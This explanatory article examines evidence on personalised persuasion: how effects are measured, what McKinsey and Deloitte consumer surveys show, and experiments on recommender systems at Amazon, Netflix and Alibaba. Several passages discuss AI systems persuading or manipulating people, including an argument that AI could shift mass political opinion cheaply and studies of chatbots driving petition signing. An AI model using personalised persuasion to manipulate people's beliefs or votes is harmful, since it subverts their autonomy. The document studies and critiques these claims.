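# Personalisation as a persuasion technique, from product recommendations to AI systems

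## What personalised persuasion is and how it is measured

Personalised persuasion uses information about a particular person to decide what to show or tell them, in order to change what they believe or do. A shop practises it when it ranks products by a customer's past purchases, and so does a campaign that sends young renters one argument for a housing bill and retired homeowners another. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) traces the idea back to Aristotle, but software has made it cheap enough to tailor persuasion to one person at a time.

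Many writers assume that personalised persuasion works better than addressing everyone alike. In *Artificial Influence*, an analysis of the risks of persuasive AI, Burtell and Woodside (2023) write that persuasion is "most effective when it is personal". They cite a consumer survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 76% of customers reported frustration at recommendations that lacked personalisation and 78% said personalisation made them more likely to buy again. As further support, they suggest that recommender systems, which predict which items a person will choose or like and rank them accordingly, might also tailor how they recommend a product.

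Burtell and Woodside then apply this reasoning to politics. Campaigns now pay for advertising and door-knocking that may not work. An AI system with a personal connection to each voter could do the same job for less money and with almost no people. Ideas normally spread from one persuaded person to the next, but such a system could reach millions directly, so mass opinion might shift quickly.

That argument depends heavily on its first step, but neither piece of evidence for that step makes the comparison that "most effective" requires. Customers' dislike of irrelevant recommendations does not show how they would respond to a good recommendation that everyone receives. The suggestion about recommender systems concerns what software might do. It comes from *Persuade Me!* by Sanchez-Corcuera, Casado-Mansilla and colleagues (2019). They did build a system that picks persuasive strategies for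 people with similar characteristics, but their data came from office workers and their aim was to save energy at work.

The claim may still be true, and people still make it. Kellogg Insight, describing a research framework by the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, reports that the common theme of work on generative AI is that individualised messages outperform generic ones. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no such advantage when OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the messages. Part of this disagreement is about definitions and measures.

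Definitions of persuasion differ in whether they cover changes in behaviour as well as belief. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. Their example is the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though nobody had designed it to have that effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. This definition suits commerce better, since a shop can sell more of a shoe by moving it to the top of the page without changing what anyone believes about shoes. The same paper treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers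 disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. Personalisation can be used for either, as when a doctor explains a treatment in terms of the patient's job or a fraudster tailors a message using the victim's posts.

A generic message, the opposite of a personalised one, is sent unchanged to everyone and is ideally the best single message available. In politics, personalisation is often called microtargeting, which means sending different messages to narrowly defined groups or individuals. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) defines both personalisation and microtargeting as tailoring messages to an individual or group to enhance their persuasiveness. This definition describes the sender's aim, and experiments are needed to test whether the tailoring achieves it.

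### The item and the argument

An online shop that sells running shoes can personalise the item by using what it knows about a customer to choose which shoe to show, such as one with deep treads for a trail runner or a light pavement shoe for a commuter. It can also show both customers the same shoe and personalise the argument for it, telling one that sports physiotherapists recommend it and the other that it is this month's best seller.

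A well-chosen recommendation fits something the customer already wants, so it may need no persuasion at all. Tailoring the argument doesn't make the product any better for the customer, so any gain has to come from people responding differently to different reasons for buying it.

Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, make the same distinction between the end of a request and the means of making it. They take six persuasion principles, or general ways of making a request more persuasive, from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocity, scarcity, authority, commitment, consensus and liking. A digital coach whose only aim is to get people to exercise more could have one user set targets (commitment), put another in touch with fellow exercisers (consensus) and send a third advice from a fitness instructor (authority). Because a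 principle is not tied to any particular request, what is learned about a person's response to it can be used in other requests. For example, a record of how readily a customer defers to experts, part of what researchers call a persuasion profile, might help sell that customer a mortgage, whereas knowing their taste in running shoes would help little.

The distinction also limits how far evidence from shops applies to politics. A retailer can usually offer each customer a different product, but a campaign for a bill can personalise only the argument, because the bill is the same for every voter. Burtell and Woodside's two supporting points also concern different kinds of personalisation. The survey figure about frustration concerns recommendations, which mostly personalise the item, while the proposal about recommender systems concerns the argument. If an experiment changes both at once,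 for example by comparing a personalised advert for one shoe with a generic advert for another, its results cannot show which change caused a difference in sales.

### What researchers count as persuasion

The easiest way to measure persuasion is to ask people to read a message and rate how persuasive they find it. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* used a five-point scale for political adverts that matched or clashed with readers' personalities. In a simulation of 100,000 readers, moving from a typical degree of mismatch to none carried an estimated 2,490 more of them past the midpoint of the scale. These readers would rate an advert as persuasive, but would not necessarily change their vote.

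Attitude change is a more demanding test. Participants state how far they support something, usually before and after the message, and the researcher compares their answers with those of a control group. Purchase intention, meaning what people say they would buy, is a similar measure because it also relies on self-report. Clicks, purchases, donations and signatures are behaviour, but clicks are weaker evidence than purchases because clicking is free and an advert can attract many clicks from people who then buy nothing.

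One of these outcomes can change without the others. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes two studies in which researchers varied an AI agent's emotional language and personality in conversations about charitable giving. People's trust and empathy changed, but their donations did not consistently change with them.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested the gap between attitude and behaviour directly. They had 14,779 British adults talk with AI models, either about a real petition or, in the control group, about something neutral. In the second of two experiments, the persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the model to supply information about the issue changed attitudes most, but it was the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures. Across the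 eight, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.18, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

Older evidence points the other way. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* drew on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The new result is also uncertain because the correlation is based on only eight strategies, and a rough 95% interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. Attitude change is therefore a usable but uncertain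 stand-in for behaviour, and studies that count purchases or signatures deserve more weight in predicting what people will do.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who see a generic advert buy the shoe, and 12 of every 100 who see a personalised one. This difference can be reported as 2 percentage points or as a 20% rise in sales, which sounds larger but describes the same result. Some studies instead report an odds ratio. The odds of buying are the number of buyers divided by the number of non-buyers, which is 12/88 for the personalised advert and 10/90 for the generic one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.23. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

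These figures depend heavily on the starting point. A rise from 50 buyers in 100 to 52 is again 2 percentage points, but the odds ratio is only 1.08. A rise from 1 buyer in 1,000 to 2 is only a tenth of a percentage point, but the odds ratio is about 2. An advertiser could truthfully say that personalisation had doubled sales in the second case.

In attitude research, a percentage point often refers to a point on a scale rather than a share of people. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, for instance, converts shifts of 0.05 to 0.08 units on its attitude measure into 2.5 to 4 percentage points. An average shift of 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale could mean everyone moved slightly or a few people moved a long way.

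Researchers can compare results from studies that use different scales by converting them to standardised effect sizes. A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 5 points is an effect of 0.2. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations, while signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. These increases are in different units, so readers can't directly compare their sizes.

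A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. *Does tailoring matter?*, a meta-analysis of 57 studies of printed health materials with 58,454 participants, found an average effect of tailoring on behaviour of r = 0.074. If two groups are the same size and half of all the people in them change their behaviour, a correlation of 0.074 means that 53.7% change in the tailored group and 46.3% in the other.

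A statistically significant effect can still be small. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates that personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect of AI conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the effect.

### Compared with what?

The choice of comparison message can matter more than any of these units. Suppose a company has three adverts for one shoe, and half its customers defer to experts while the other half follow the crowd. An advert quoting physiotherapists brings in 9 extra buyers per 1,000 among those who defer to experts and 3 per 1,000 among those who follow the crowd. An advert about the shoe's popularity does the reverse. A third advert, which explains how the sole protects the knee, brings in 9 per 1,000 in both groups.

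The company personalises by sending the expert advert to people who defer to experts and the popularity advert to people who follow the crowd. This wins 9 extra buyers per 1,000. How effective the personalisation looks depends on what everyone else receives.

| What the comparison group sees | Extra buyers per 1,000 in that group | Apparent gain from personalising |
|---|---|---|
| No advert | 0 | 9 |
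| The mismatched advert | 3 | 6 |
| One of the three adverts, picked at random | 7 | 2 |
| The best generic advert (the sole) | 9 | 0 |

The personalised adverts are the same in every row, but their apparent effect depends on the message they are compared with. They look strong against a mismatched message, which is one written for a different kind of person. They do modestly better than an average generic message and no better than the best generic one, in which case the company gained nothing from the money it spent on customer data.

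The example also assumes that the company never misjudges a customer. If the advert about the sole won only 8 buyers per 1,000, personalised adverts would win more only if the company sorted more than five in six customers correctly. Below that, the mismatched adverts would lose more buyers than the matched ones gained.

There is a general limit here. Write e(i, m) for the effect of message m on person i. The most that choosing among a fixed set of messages can add is

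average over i of [max over m of e(i, m)] − max over m of [average over i of e(i, m)].

The first term is the result when each person gets the message that works best on them, and the second is the result when everyone gets the message that works best on average. In the example both are 9, so the difference is zero. Without the advert about the sole, the second term falls to 6 and personalisation could add 3. The gain depends on how differently people respond, so if one message is best for everybody, even perfect knowledge of each person adds nothing.

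Hackenburg and Margetts made this comparison by having GPT-4 write political messages based on participants' own demographic and political details, on false details, or on none. On support for NATO, the correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 5.62 percentage points relative to a control group, the falsely tailored ones by 0.96 and the generic one by 8.37. Comparing only the two tailored versions would have suggested a large benefit from personalisation, but because the generic message did better than both, the whole gap between them came from the damage done by false tailoring. NATO was the clearest case of the four issues tested, and on digital privacy true and false tailoring did equally well. Averaged over all four issues, the effects were 4.83 points for correct tailoring, 3.12 for false and 6.20 for generic, and only the difference between false and generic was statistically significant.

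Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, argue that studies commonly confound the benefit of a matched message with the harm of a mismatched one, and their two experiments show that mismatching can reduce persuasion. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports results consistent with this for donation appeals. Falsely personalised appeals did worst in both of its studies, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one. Psychologists can still compare matched with mismatched messages to test whether the fit between message and person matters, but advertisers can't use that comparison to decide whether to replace a good generic campaign.

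Personalised messages sometimes outperform even the best single message. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues first tested video adverts for two US policies on more than 23,000 people to find which advert worked best overall and which worked best on whom. They then showed over 5,000 new participants either the best overall advert, a random one, one matched to their characteristics, or only basic information about the policy. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, matching on one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advert. Matching on several characteristics added nothing further, and the benefit differed substantially between the two policies.

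## What consumer surveys asked and what they can show

The two percentages that Burtell and Woodside cite, on frustration and on buying again, come from McKinsey's survey of 1,013 American adults on 7 and 8 September 2021. *The value of getting personalization right—or wrong—is multiplying* (Arora, Ensslen and colleagues, 2021) also reports that 71% of consumers expect companies to personalise interactions, and that 76% are more likely to consider buying from companies that do. Writers who repeat these figures tend to leave out the survey questions, which McKinsey printed in small notes beneath its charts.

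### The wording of the questions

McKinsey asked people how far they agreed with a series of statements about personalised communications, products and services. They could strongly disagree, disagree, somewhat disagree, somewhat agree, agree or strongly agree. The scale had no midpoint, so people without a view had to lean one way or the other. Arora and colleagues give only the combined percentages for the three kinds of agreement, which do not show whether the agreement was mostly firm or mostly mild.

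| Statement, in substance | Share agreeing | McKinsey's summary |
|---|---|---|
| I expect communications and products tailored to my needs | 71% | Consumers expect personalised interactions |
| Irrelevant recommendations are frustrating | 76% | Consumers get frustrated when companies do not personalise |
| I am more likely to consider buying from businesses that treat me in a personalised way | 76% | Personalised communications are a key factor in considering a brand |
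| I am more likely to buy again from businesses that personalise | 78% | Personalised content makes people more likely to buy again |

The claim about frustration differs most from the question asked. The survey statement was that it is frustrating when a business "shows or recommends me things that are not relevant to me". A generic list of best-sellers may contain exactly the shoe a customer wants, and a personalised recommendation can be irrelevant, as when a shop keeps advertising trail shoes to a customer who once bought a pair as a present. That customer would agree with McKinsey's statement. McKinsey introduced the statements as being about personalised communications, so she might have been complaining about personalisation that had gone wrong. Other people who agreed may have wanted fewer recommendations of any kind.

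McKinsey itself replaced irrelevance with a lack of personalisation, in a chart heading about consumers who get frustrated when they don't find personalisation. *If You Know Me, Show It*, a MediaPost article for marketers, describes the 76% as frustrated "when it's not there". McKinsey repeats the claim in its explainer *What is personalization*, where it also concedes that an advert can be so relevant that it puts people off the product. Burtell and Woodside came closer to the original question by writing about recommendations, but they made the same substitution.

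Another weakness of the statements about expecting personalisation and buying again is that each covers communications and products together. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises against such double-barrelled questions because the answers are hard to interpret. Here the two halves correspond to personalising the argument and personalising the item. A runner who only wants a shop to show shoes in her size would agree that she is more likely to buy there again, and so would someone who likes adverts written for him. The 78% therefore can't show whether people respond to tailored arguments.

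McKinsey did ask about some practices separately. People rated how important each of eleven actions was when they bought from a business for the first time, and McKinsey reported the share who answered "important", "very important" or "extremely important". Relevant recommendations scored 67% and messages tailored to the customer's needs 66%, but addressing the customer personally scored only 54%. The highest score, 75%, was for making shops and websites easy to navigate, which a company can do for every customer at once without knowing anything about them.

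### Why people agree with statements

Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are shown, especially when they know little about the subject or have no strong opinion. Researchers call this acquiescence bias. Pew Research Center recommends asking respondents to choose between alternative statements instead.

The polling company YouGov tested how a question's format affects answers by randomly giving people different versions of a question about British help for Ukraine. 24% agreed that the government was not doing enough when asked whether they agreed or disagreed, but 17% said it was doing too little when they could choose between too little, too much and about the right amount.

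Including a reason in the statement can have a larger effect. When YouGov asked whether people agreed that Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights to gain better control of its borders, 38% agreed, but only 20% favoured leaving when the question was neutral. Similarly, 61% agreed that Britain should stay in to protect everyone's rights, while 48% favoured staying when the question was neutral.

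McKinsey's statements also encouraged people to agree, since few would object to products "tailored to my needs". A more balanced question might have offered a choice between a shop that shows everyone its best offers and one that tracks what each customer buys to select offers for them. Still, taking even 18 points off McKinsey's 76% would leave a majority, so the question format probably didn't create the result by itself, though it makes the exact percentages hard to rely on.

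Some respondents in online polls agree with almost anything because they click through without reading. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes tests of ways to remove them. One measure of data quality was the share of people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Trap questions and an automated screening service improved the data somewhat, but matching people to voter records did not reduce error. McKinsey weighted its sample to match the adult population, which doesn't remove careless answers, and did not state how it recruited people or whether it screened them.

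### From stated intention to purchase

The statement about buying again is much vaguer than the questions market researchers normally use to measure purchase intention. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) describes the standard form, in which researchers ask people how likely they are to buy a particular product within a particular number of months. People answer on a scale from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy", and researchers can later check whether they bought it. McKinsey's statement included no product, price or date, so nobody could check people's answers against their purchases.

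It also asked people to make a difficult comparison. To know that personalisation makes her more likely to return to a shop, a customer would have to know how often she would have returned without it, but she has experienced only one of the two situations.

Well-designed questions about what people intend to buy help to predict sales. In *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) tested them on four data sets, one on French car sales, two on American car sales and one on American wireless telephone subscriptions. They compared four ways of forecasting from intentions with a simple projection of past sales. All four did better than the projection on every data set, and averaging them cut the error by about a third. An earlier study by other researchers had found intentions of little value for forecasting car and house sales, so the question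 was not settled.

Armstrong and colleagues chose these products because they expected people's stated intentions to help predict sales. People plan expensive purchases in advance, and few learn anything over a short period that changes their plans. Someone who agrees in general terms that she prefers businesses that personalise has no such plan. Even for cars, raw answers can overstate or understate sales, and the researchers recommend correcting them with past purchase data where possible.

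Intentions can also be a good guide to who will buy but fail to predict most purchases. Suppose that 10 households in 100 plan to buy a car and 5 of them do, while 7 of the other 90 buy one unexpectedly because an old car breaks down or somebody gets a pay rise. Households with a plan are more than six times as likely to buy, but the others make 7 of the 12 purchases. Armstrong and colleagues note that many studies have found this pattern.

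Even if people's stated intentions to buy predict sales, personalisation that raises those intentions may raise purchases by less. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), a meta-analysis of 47 experiments, found that treatments that raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by 0.36 standard deviations. The research came from social and health psychology, so the ratio may differ for shopping. Researchers in those experiments had first shown that the treatment raised intentions relative to a control group. McKinsey had no control group and showed nobody a personalised or generic message, so its survey can't establish that personalisation raises intentions.

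The same gap affects surveys in which people describe their own past behaviour. Periscope by McKinsey, the consultancy's marketing software business, surveyed about 2,500 people in four countries for *The art of personalization* (2019) and asked what share of personalised messages they had acted on. The average answers were 37% in the United States, 31% in France, 27% in Germany and 26% in Britain. Periscope called this response impressive, but gave no equivalent figure for generic messages.

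The missing comparison matters more because of the reasons people gave for acting on the messages. In all four countries, the most common reason was that the message offered a good deal, which a shop can offer to everyone. The next most common reason in the United States (47%) and Britain (45%) was that people had wanted to buy the product anyway. In those cases, the message may have reached the right person without adding a sale.

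Discounts also complicate the findings of Deloitte Digital's *Personalization* (2024). Nearly three in four of the 1,000 consumers in its survey were more likely to buy from brands that personalise, and Deloitte adds that they spend 37% more with those brands, a figure based on the survey rather than sales records. But 78% wanted personalisation that would save them money, and 84% said special discounts or bundles had a medium or high influence on their purchases. If a personalised offer is also cheaper, the lower price could explain the extra spending.

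Consumers may not know when a company has personalised something. Consumers in Deloitte's survey recognised 43% of their experiences with brands as personalised, while executives in a parallel survey said they personalised 61%. The two groups were not describing the same experiences, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much personalisation consumers miss. But it suggests that people would struggle to report how personalisation affects what they buy.

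Deloitte also gives an example of stated preferences that don't match behaviour. Email was the preferred channel for personalised marketing among 69% of consumers, yet people open fewer than a quarter of marketing emails on average. Deloitte suggests that people may like email because they can choose whether to engage with it. People can reasonably prefer a channel because it is easy to ignore, so a company can't use the 69% to predict how much attention its emails will get.

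### The revenue figures

Arora and colleagues also made claims about company revenue, which appear to be closer to behaviour than survey answers are. They wrote that personalisation most often raises revenue by 10% to 15%, but gave no source or method for this range. Business Chief repeated it in the headline *McKinsey: Prioritise personalisation for 10-15% revenue lift*. Three years earlier, in McKinsey's *Only 40% of personalized messages feel personal, our consumer research reveals*, the company's head of personalisation had put the average gain at 10% to 30%, also without a source.

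In February 2021, McKinsey asked 100 consumer businesses what percentage of their revenue came from personalised marketing. Businesses that had begun online put it at about 25%, physical shops at 10% to 20%, and companies that don't deal directly with their customers, such as makers of packaged food, at 5% to 10%. These answers don't measure how much revenue the marketing added. If a supermarket reminds a customer about the coffee she buys every month, it can credit the whole sale to personalised marketing even if she was about to buy the coffee anyway.

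The best-known revenue claim is that faster-growing companies get 40% more of their revenue from personalisation than slower-growing ones. This is based on 20 companies, none of which had a direct relationship with consumers. McKinsey split them into two groups of ten by revenue growth over the previous year and compared their answers. With groups this small, one or two unusual companies could account for much of the difference.

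The 40% is also a relative difference, so the actual gap may be small. If the slower-growing companies got 6% of their revenue from personalised marketing, the faster-growing ones would have got 8.4%. Growth may also have come first, because a company with rising sales has more money to spend on marketing software. In the report's introduction, Arora and colleagues wrote that companies that excel at personalisation generate 40% more revenue from it than average companies. But McKinsey had sorted the 20 companies by growth and had not measured how good they were at personalisation.

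Deloitte found a similar association among larger companies. Those with the most advanced personalisation were more likely to have exceeded their revenue goals, but they also devoted 66% of their marketing budgets to it, compared with 38% at the least advanced companies. Deloitte rated how advanced companies were partly on their data capabilities and organisational structure. Companies that do well on those measures may be better run in general, and might have exceeded their goals with generic marketing too.

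All of these sponsors sell help with personalisation. Arora and colleagues end by presenting McKinsey's CustomerOne approach, Periscope sells marketing software, and Deloitte advises companies on the kind of projects its survey recommends. This doesn't mean that anyone falsified the answers, and the sponsors did publish results that were unflattering to current practice. Periscope reported in 2019 that the share of people who felt that most messages were not created for them at all ranged from 36% in the United States to 47% in France. But a company selling personalisation can use such a result to argue that its clients need better software, just as readily as it can use a favourable one to argue that they should send more personalised messages.

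### Expectations and annoyance

The surveys are better evidence of what people want from companies than of what influences them. Most Americans probably expect some personalisation, since 71% is well above half even after a generous allowance for agreement bias. Questions about how much people like or care about personalisation produce lower figures. In Periscope's 2018 survey, 50% of Americans said they liked receiving personalised messages, compared with 38% of people in France, 37% in Britain and 29% in Germany.

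In a Deloitte survey, about half of Gen Z and millennial consumers called personalised experiences very or extremely important, compared with 25% of Gen X and 16% of baby boomers. Weighted by each generation's share of the sample, that is roughly 36% overall. Everyone surveyed had recently used an online service and dealt with a brand digitally, so the figure for the whole population may be lower.

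The evidence of annoyance is more consistent, and much of that annoyance has little to do with a lack of personalisation. When Periscope asked people in 2019 why they unsubscribed from personalised messages, the most common reason, given by 62% to 68% in each country, was that the messages came too often. Many also complained about messages they had never signed up for. Offers that didn't match their tastes came third overall, at 47% to 58%. Better targeting could reduce the mismatched offers, but sending fewer messages would deal with the most common complaint.

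People who want relevant messages can also dislike how companies make them relevant. About 40% of people in each of the four countries Periscope surveyed found messages that tracked their location creepy, and 42% in France objected to companies sharing their browsing history. EconoTimes' *Attentive Surveys Find Demand for Relevant Messages and Data Control* reports the same combination in two surveys that Attentive, a marketing software company, released in 2026. Consumers wanted more relevant messages from brands, but 64% in one survey worried about uses of their data that they did not understand. Whether people agree that products should fit their needs is therefore a poor guide to whether they accept the data collection involved.

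Companies have begun to ask similar questions about AI. *AI tools reshape US consumer loyalty, Amperity says* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans by Amperity, which sells software for managing customer data. Among those who used generative AI, 80% said they sometimes or often acted on its recommendations, which included clicking a link as well as buying something. In the other Attentive survey, most people who shopped with AI checked the information elsewhere before they bought.

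Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. This is compatible with Amperity's result, which is a share of people rather than products, because a shopper who rejects most suggestions can still occasionally act on one. Neither figure shows how many of the accepted products the same shoppers would have picked from an ordinary list of best-sellers.

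## Choosing the item: what recommendations add

A shop can replace personalised recommendations with popular products for some of its customers to measure how many purchases the recommendations add, which surveys can't show. The Chinese shopping platform Alibaba has run almost exactly this experiment, and researchers at Netflix have estimated how a similar change would affect viewing. Personalised recommendations did better in both cases, but they added far less than the number of clicks on them would suggest, because people often find the same or similar things on their own.

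### From past behaviour to a ranking

A recommender system starts with a record of what people have bought, watched, rated or clicked on. Most of the record is empty, since each person has tried only a tiny part of the catalogue. The software predicts the missing entries for one person and puts the items with the highest predictions at the top of the page.

One common method compares items with each other. In *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, Wan, Kumar and Li (2023) describe a US retailer whose software scored every pair of products each night, using the previous 30 days of visits. A pair's score rose when visitors looked at both products in one session, looked at one and bought the other, or bought both. Looking counted most. Each product's page showed the four products from the same subcategory that scored highest with it. These recommendations depend on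 the product a visitor is viewing, but two visitors on the same page see the same four products.

Matrix factorisation builds a profile of each person as well. It became well known through the Netflix Prize, a public competition to predict film ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, report that it outperformed older methods that look for similar users or items. Each film i has a short list of numbers, q_i, and each viewer u has a list of the same length, p_u. To predict a rating, the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

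predicted rating = q_i · p_u = q_i1 p_u1 + q_i2 p_u2 + …

It finds the numbers by adjusting them until the following total, taken over all the ratings people have actually given, is as small as possible:

sum of [(actual rating − q_i · p_u)² + λ(|q_i|² + |p_u|²)]

The squared difference is the prediction error. The term with λ penalises large numbers, which keeps a few ratings from producing an extreme profile. The numbers have no labels, but they are easiest to think of as genres, as Shah (2024) does in the university lecture *Recommender Systems*.

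Suppose the first number measures action and the second measures romance. Ana gave 4 stars to a car-chase film with the numbers (2, 0) and 1 star to a period romance with the numbers (0, 2). Ignoring the penalty, her numbers must be (2, 0.5), because 2 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 0.5 = 1. Ben gave the opposite ratings, so his numbers are (0.5, 2). The software can now predict how they would rate three films that neither has seen.

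| Film | Its numbers | Prediction for Ana | Prediction for Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War film | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 2 | 3.13 |
| Spy thriller | (1.5, 1.5) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Wedding comedy | (0.5, 2) | 2 | 4.25 | 3.13 |

The best generic page puts the spy thriller first for both Ana and Ben. A personalised page puts the war film first for Ana and the wedding comedy first for Ben, which raises the predicted rating of the top film by half a star.

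This basic form of matrix factorisation ignores the order in which people watch titles. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer kind of model to predict what Netflix subscribers watch. It takes the titles a person has watched, in order, and looks up each title's numbers. A neural network gives each title a weight, and the model takes a weighted average of the numbers. If Ana's last three films were the car chase, the war film and the wedding comedy, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, her profile would become (1.25, 1.15). One comedy would have moved her from a clear preference for action to an almost even balance. The real model also transforms the numbers before and after this step, but the principle is the same.

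Netflix's recommender works in stages, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). One algorithm selects and orders the rows on the home page, and others order the titles within each row. Netflix trains the system on data such as plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings, which it treats as signs that people will keep subscribing.

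### Clicks that would have happened anyway

About 80% of viewing hours on Netflix come from recommendations, and about 30% of product page views on Amazon came from them in 2013 and 2014. These shares include choices that people would have made anyway, when a recommendation only saved them a search. The same is true of the sales that companies credit to personalised marketing.

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, tried to separate these convenience clicks from clicks that recommendations caused. They used the browsing records of 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their history. The records included 23 million visits to Amazon product pages over nine months, and the researchers found more than 4,000 cases in which traffic to one product suddenly jumped.

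When traffic to a product jumps, interest in the products recommended beside it may rise too. If an author appears on television, for example, people may look for all of her books, including the ones that Amazon recommends beside the new one. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only cases in which direct visits to the recommended products had stayed nearly constant. Since interest in those products had not risen, any extra clicks on them probably came from the recommendations.

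Suppose a book's page normally has 100 visitors a day, and 12 of them click on a recommended book. One day 1,000 extra people visit, and 30 of them click. The recommendation seems to cause about 3 clicks per 100 visits, so on a normal day it would account for 3 of the 12 clicks. The other 9 would come from people who were already interested in both books. Sharma and colleagues similarly estimated that about 3% of visits led to a click caused by the recommendation, and that at least 75% of the clicks they studied would probably have happened anyway.

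If the same proportion held for every recommendation on Amazon, recommendations would have caused roughly 8% of page views instead of 30%. A randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, cited by Sharma and colleagues, found a similar effect of 5% to 9%. The Amazon estimate has some weaknesses. It covers only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which Amazon matched to the product rather than the viewer. E-books were over-represented, as were visitors with narrow interests, who may have been less open to browsing. The records showed page views but not purchases.

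Wan and colleagues used an experiment to measure how recommendations affected purchases. For nine weeks in 2015, half of the retailer's visitors saw the four recommended products and half did not. Visitors bought something in 6.1% of product searches with recommendations and in 6.0% without them. The difference was statistically significant because the sample was large (573,665 searches), but it amounts to one extra purchase per thousand searches.

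The same experiment provides a direct check on convenience clicks. Visitors who could see the recommendations viewed an average of 0.36 recommended products per search. Visitors who could not see them still viewed an average of 0.21 products per search that the software would have recommended. Nearly three-fifths of the views would therefore have happened anyway, a smaller share than in the Amazon estimate.

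Wan and colleagues attribute the extra purchases to products that were cheaper, suited people's tastes better, or both. The cheapest product people looked at in a search cost $37.56 on average with recommendations and $37.93 without. The evidence on taste is weaker because the researchers measured fit using the same scores that had selected the recommendations, so people who saw the recommendations were likely to view products with high scores. Under both explanations, recommendations help people find better options without needing to change their preferences, as when a visitor finds a similar skirt for less money.

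### Switching off personal data at Alibaba

Alibaba compared personalised recommendations with generic ones, which neither the Amazon nor the US retail study did. The comparison took place on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, with 555,800 customers who visited the home page of Alibaba's app. For one randomly chosen group, the company stopped the recommendation software from using personal data, such as age, past clicks and past purchases. The software could still use information about products and sellers, so it mostly recommended popular products.

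*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, describes a very sharp fall in clicks and sales. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches, the share of displayed products that people clicked on fell by 75% and the value of sales fell by 81%. USC Marshall (2023), Sun's previous school, reported the second figure as an 81% decline in purchases, which makes it sound as though these customers almost stopped buying.

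The 81% applies only to purchases through the home-page recommendations. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same customers bought more through the search bar than the comparison group did. The result for the two channels combined is very different.

| | With personal data | Without personal data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders per 1,000 customers, home page | 22.1 | 3.1 | −86% |
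| Orders per 1,000 customers, search | 106.0 | 113.5 | +7% |
| **Orders per 1,000 customers, both** | **128.1** | **116.6** | **−9%** |
| Spending, home page (with-data total = 100) | 13.0 | 2.5 | −81% |
| Spending, search | 87.0 | 92.6 | +6% |
| **Spending, both** | **100** | **95.0** | **−5%** |

Even with personal data, only 13% of this spending came through the home page, and extra spending in search offset about half of the loss. The spending estimate is imprecise because a few large purchases can change it. If the errors in the two channels are independent, a rough 95% interval for total spending is from an 11% fall to a 1% rise. The number of orders varies less, and the corresponding interval is a fall of 7% to 11%. Personalisation therefore probably added orders, but far fewer than the home-page figures suggest.

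Customers' searches also point towards matching. In the categories that appeared less often on the home page, customers searched about 10% more for the kind of product they had clicked on most in the past month, but no more for other kinds. Their search terms also became longer and more specific. Many seem to have arrived with something in mind and searched for it when the home page didn't offer it.

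The generic page may have been worse than it needed to be. Alibaba removed personal data from its existing software, and the 1,000 most recommended products took up almost 90% of what people saw. A company that had to work without the data would have time to design a page that covered a wider range of tastes. But the experiment lasted only a day, and customers who kept seeing irrelevant products might eventually open the app less often. According to CKGSB, the value of sales fell more for small and medium-sized sellers (90%) than for leading ones (79%).

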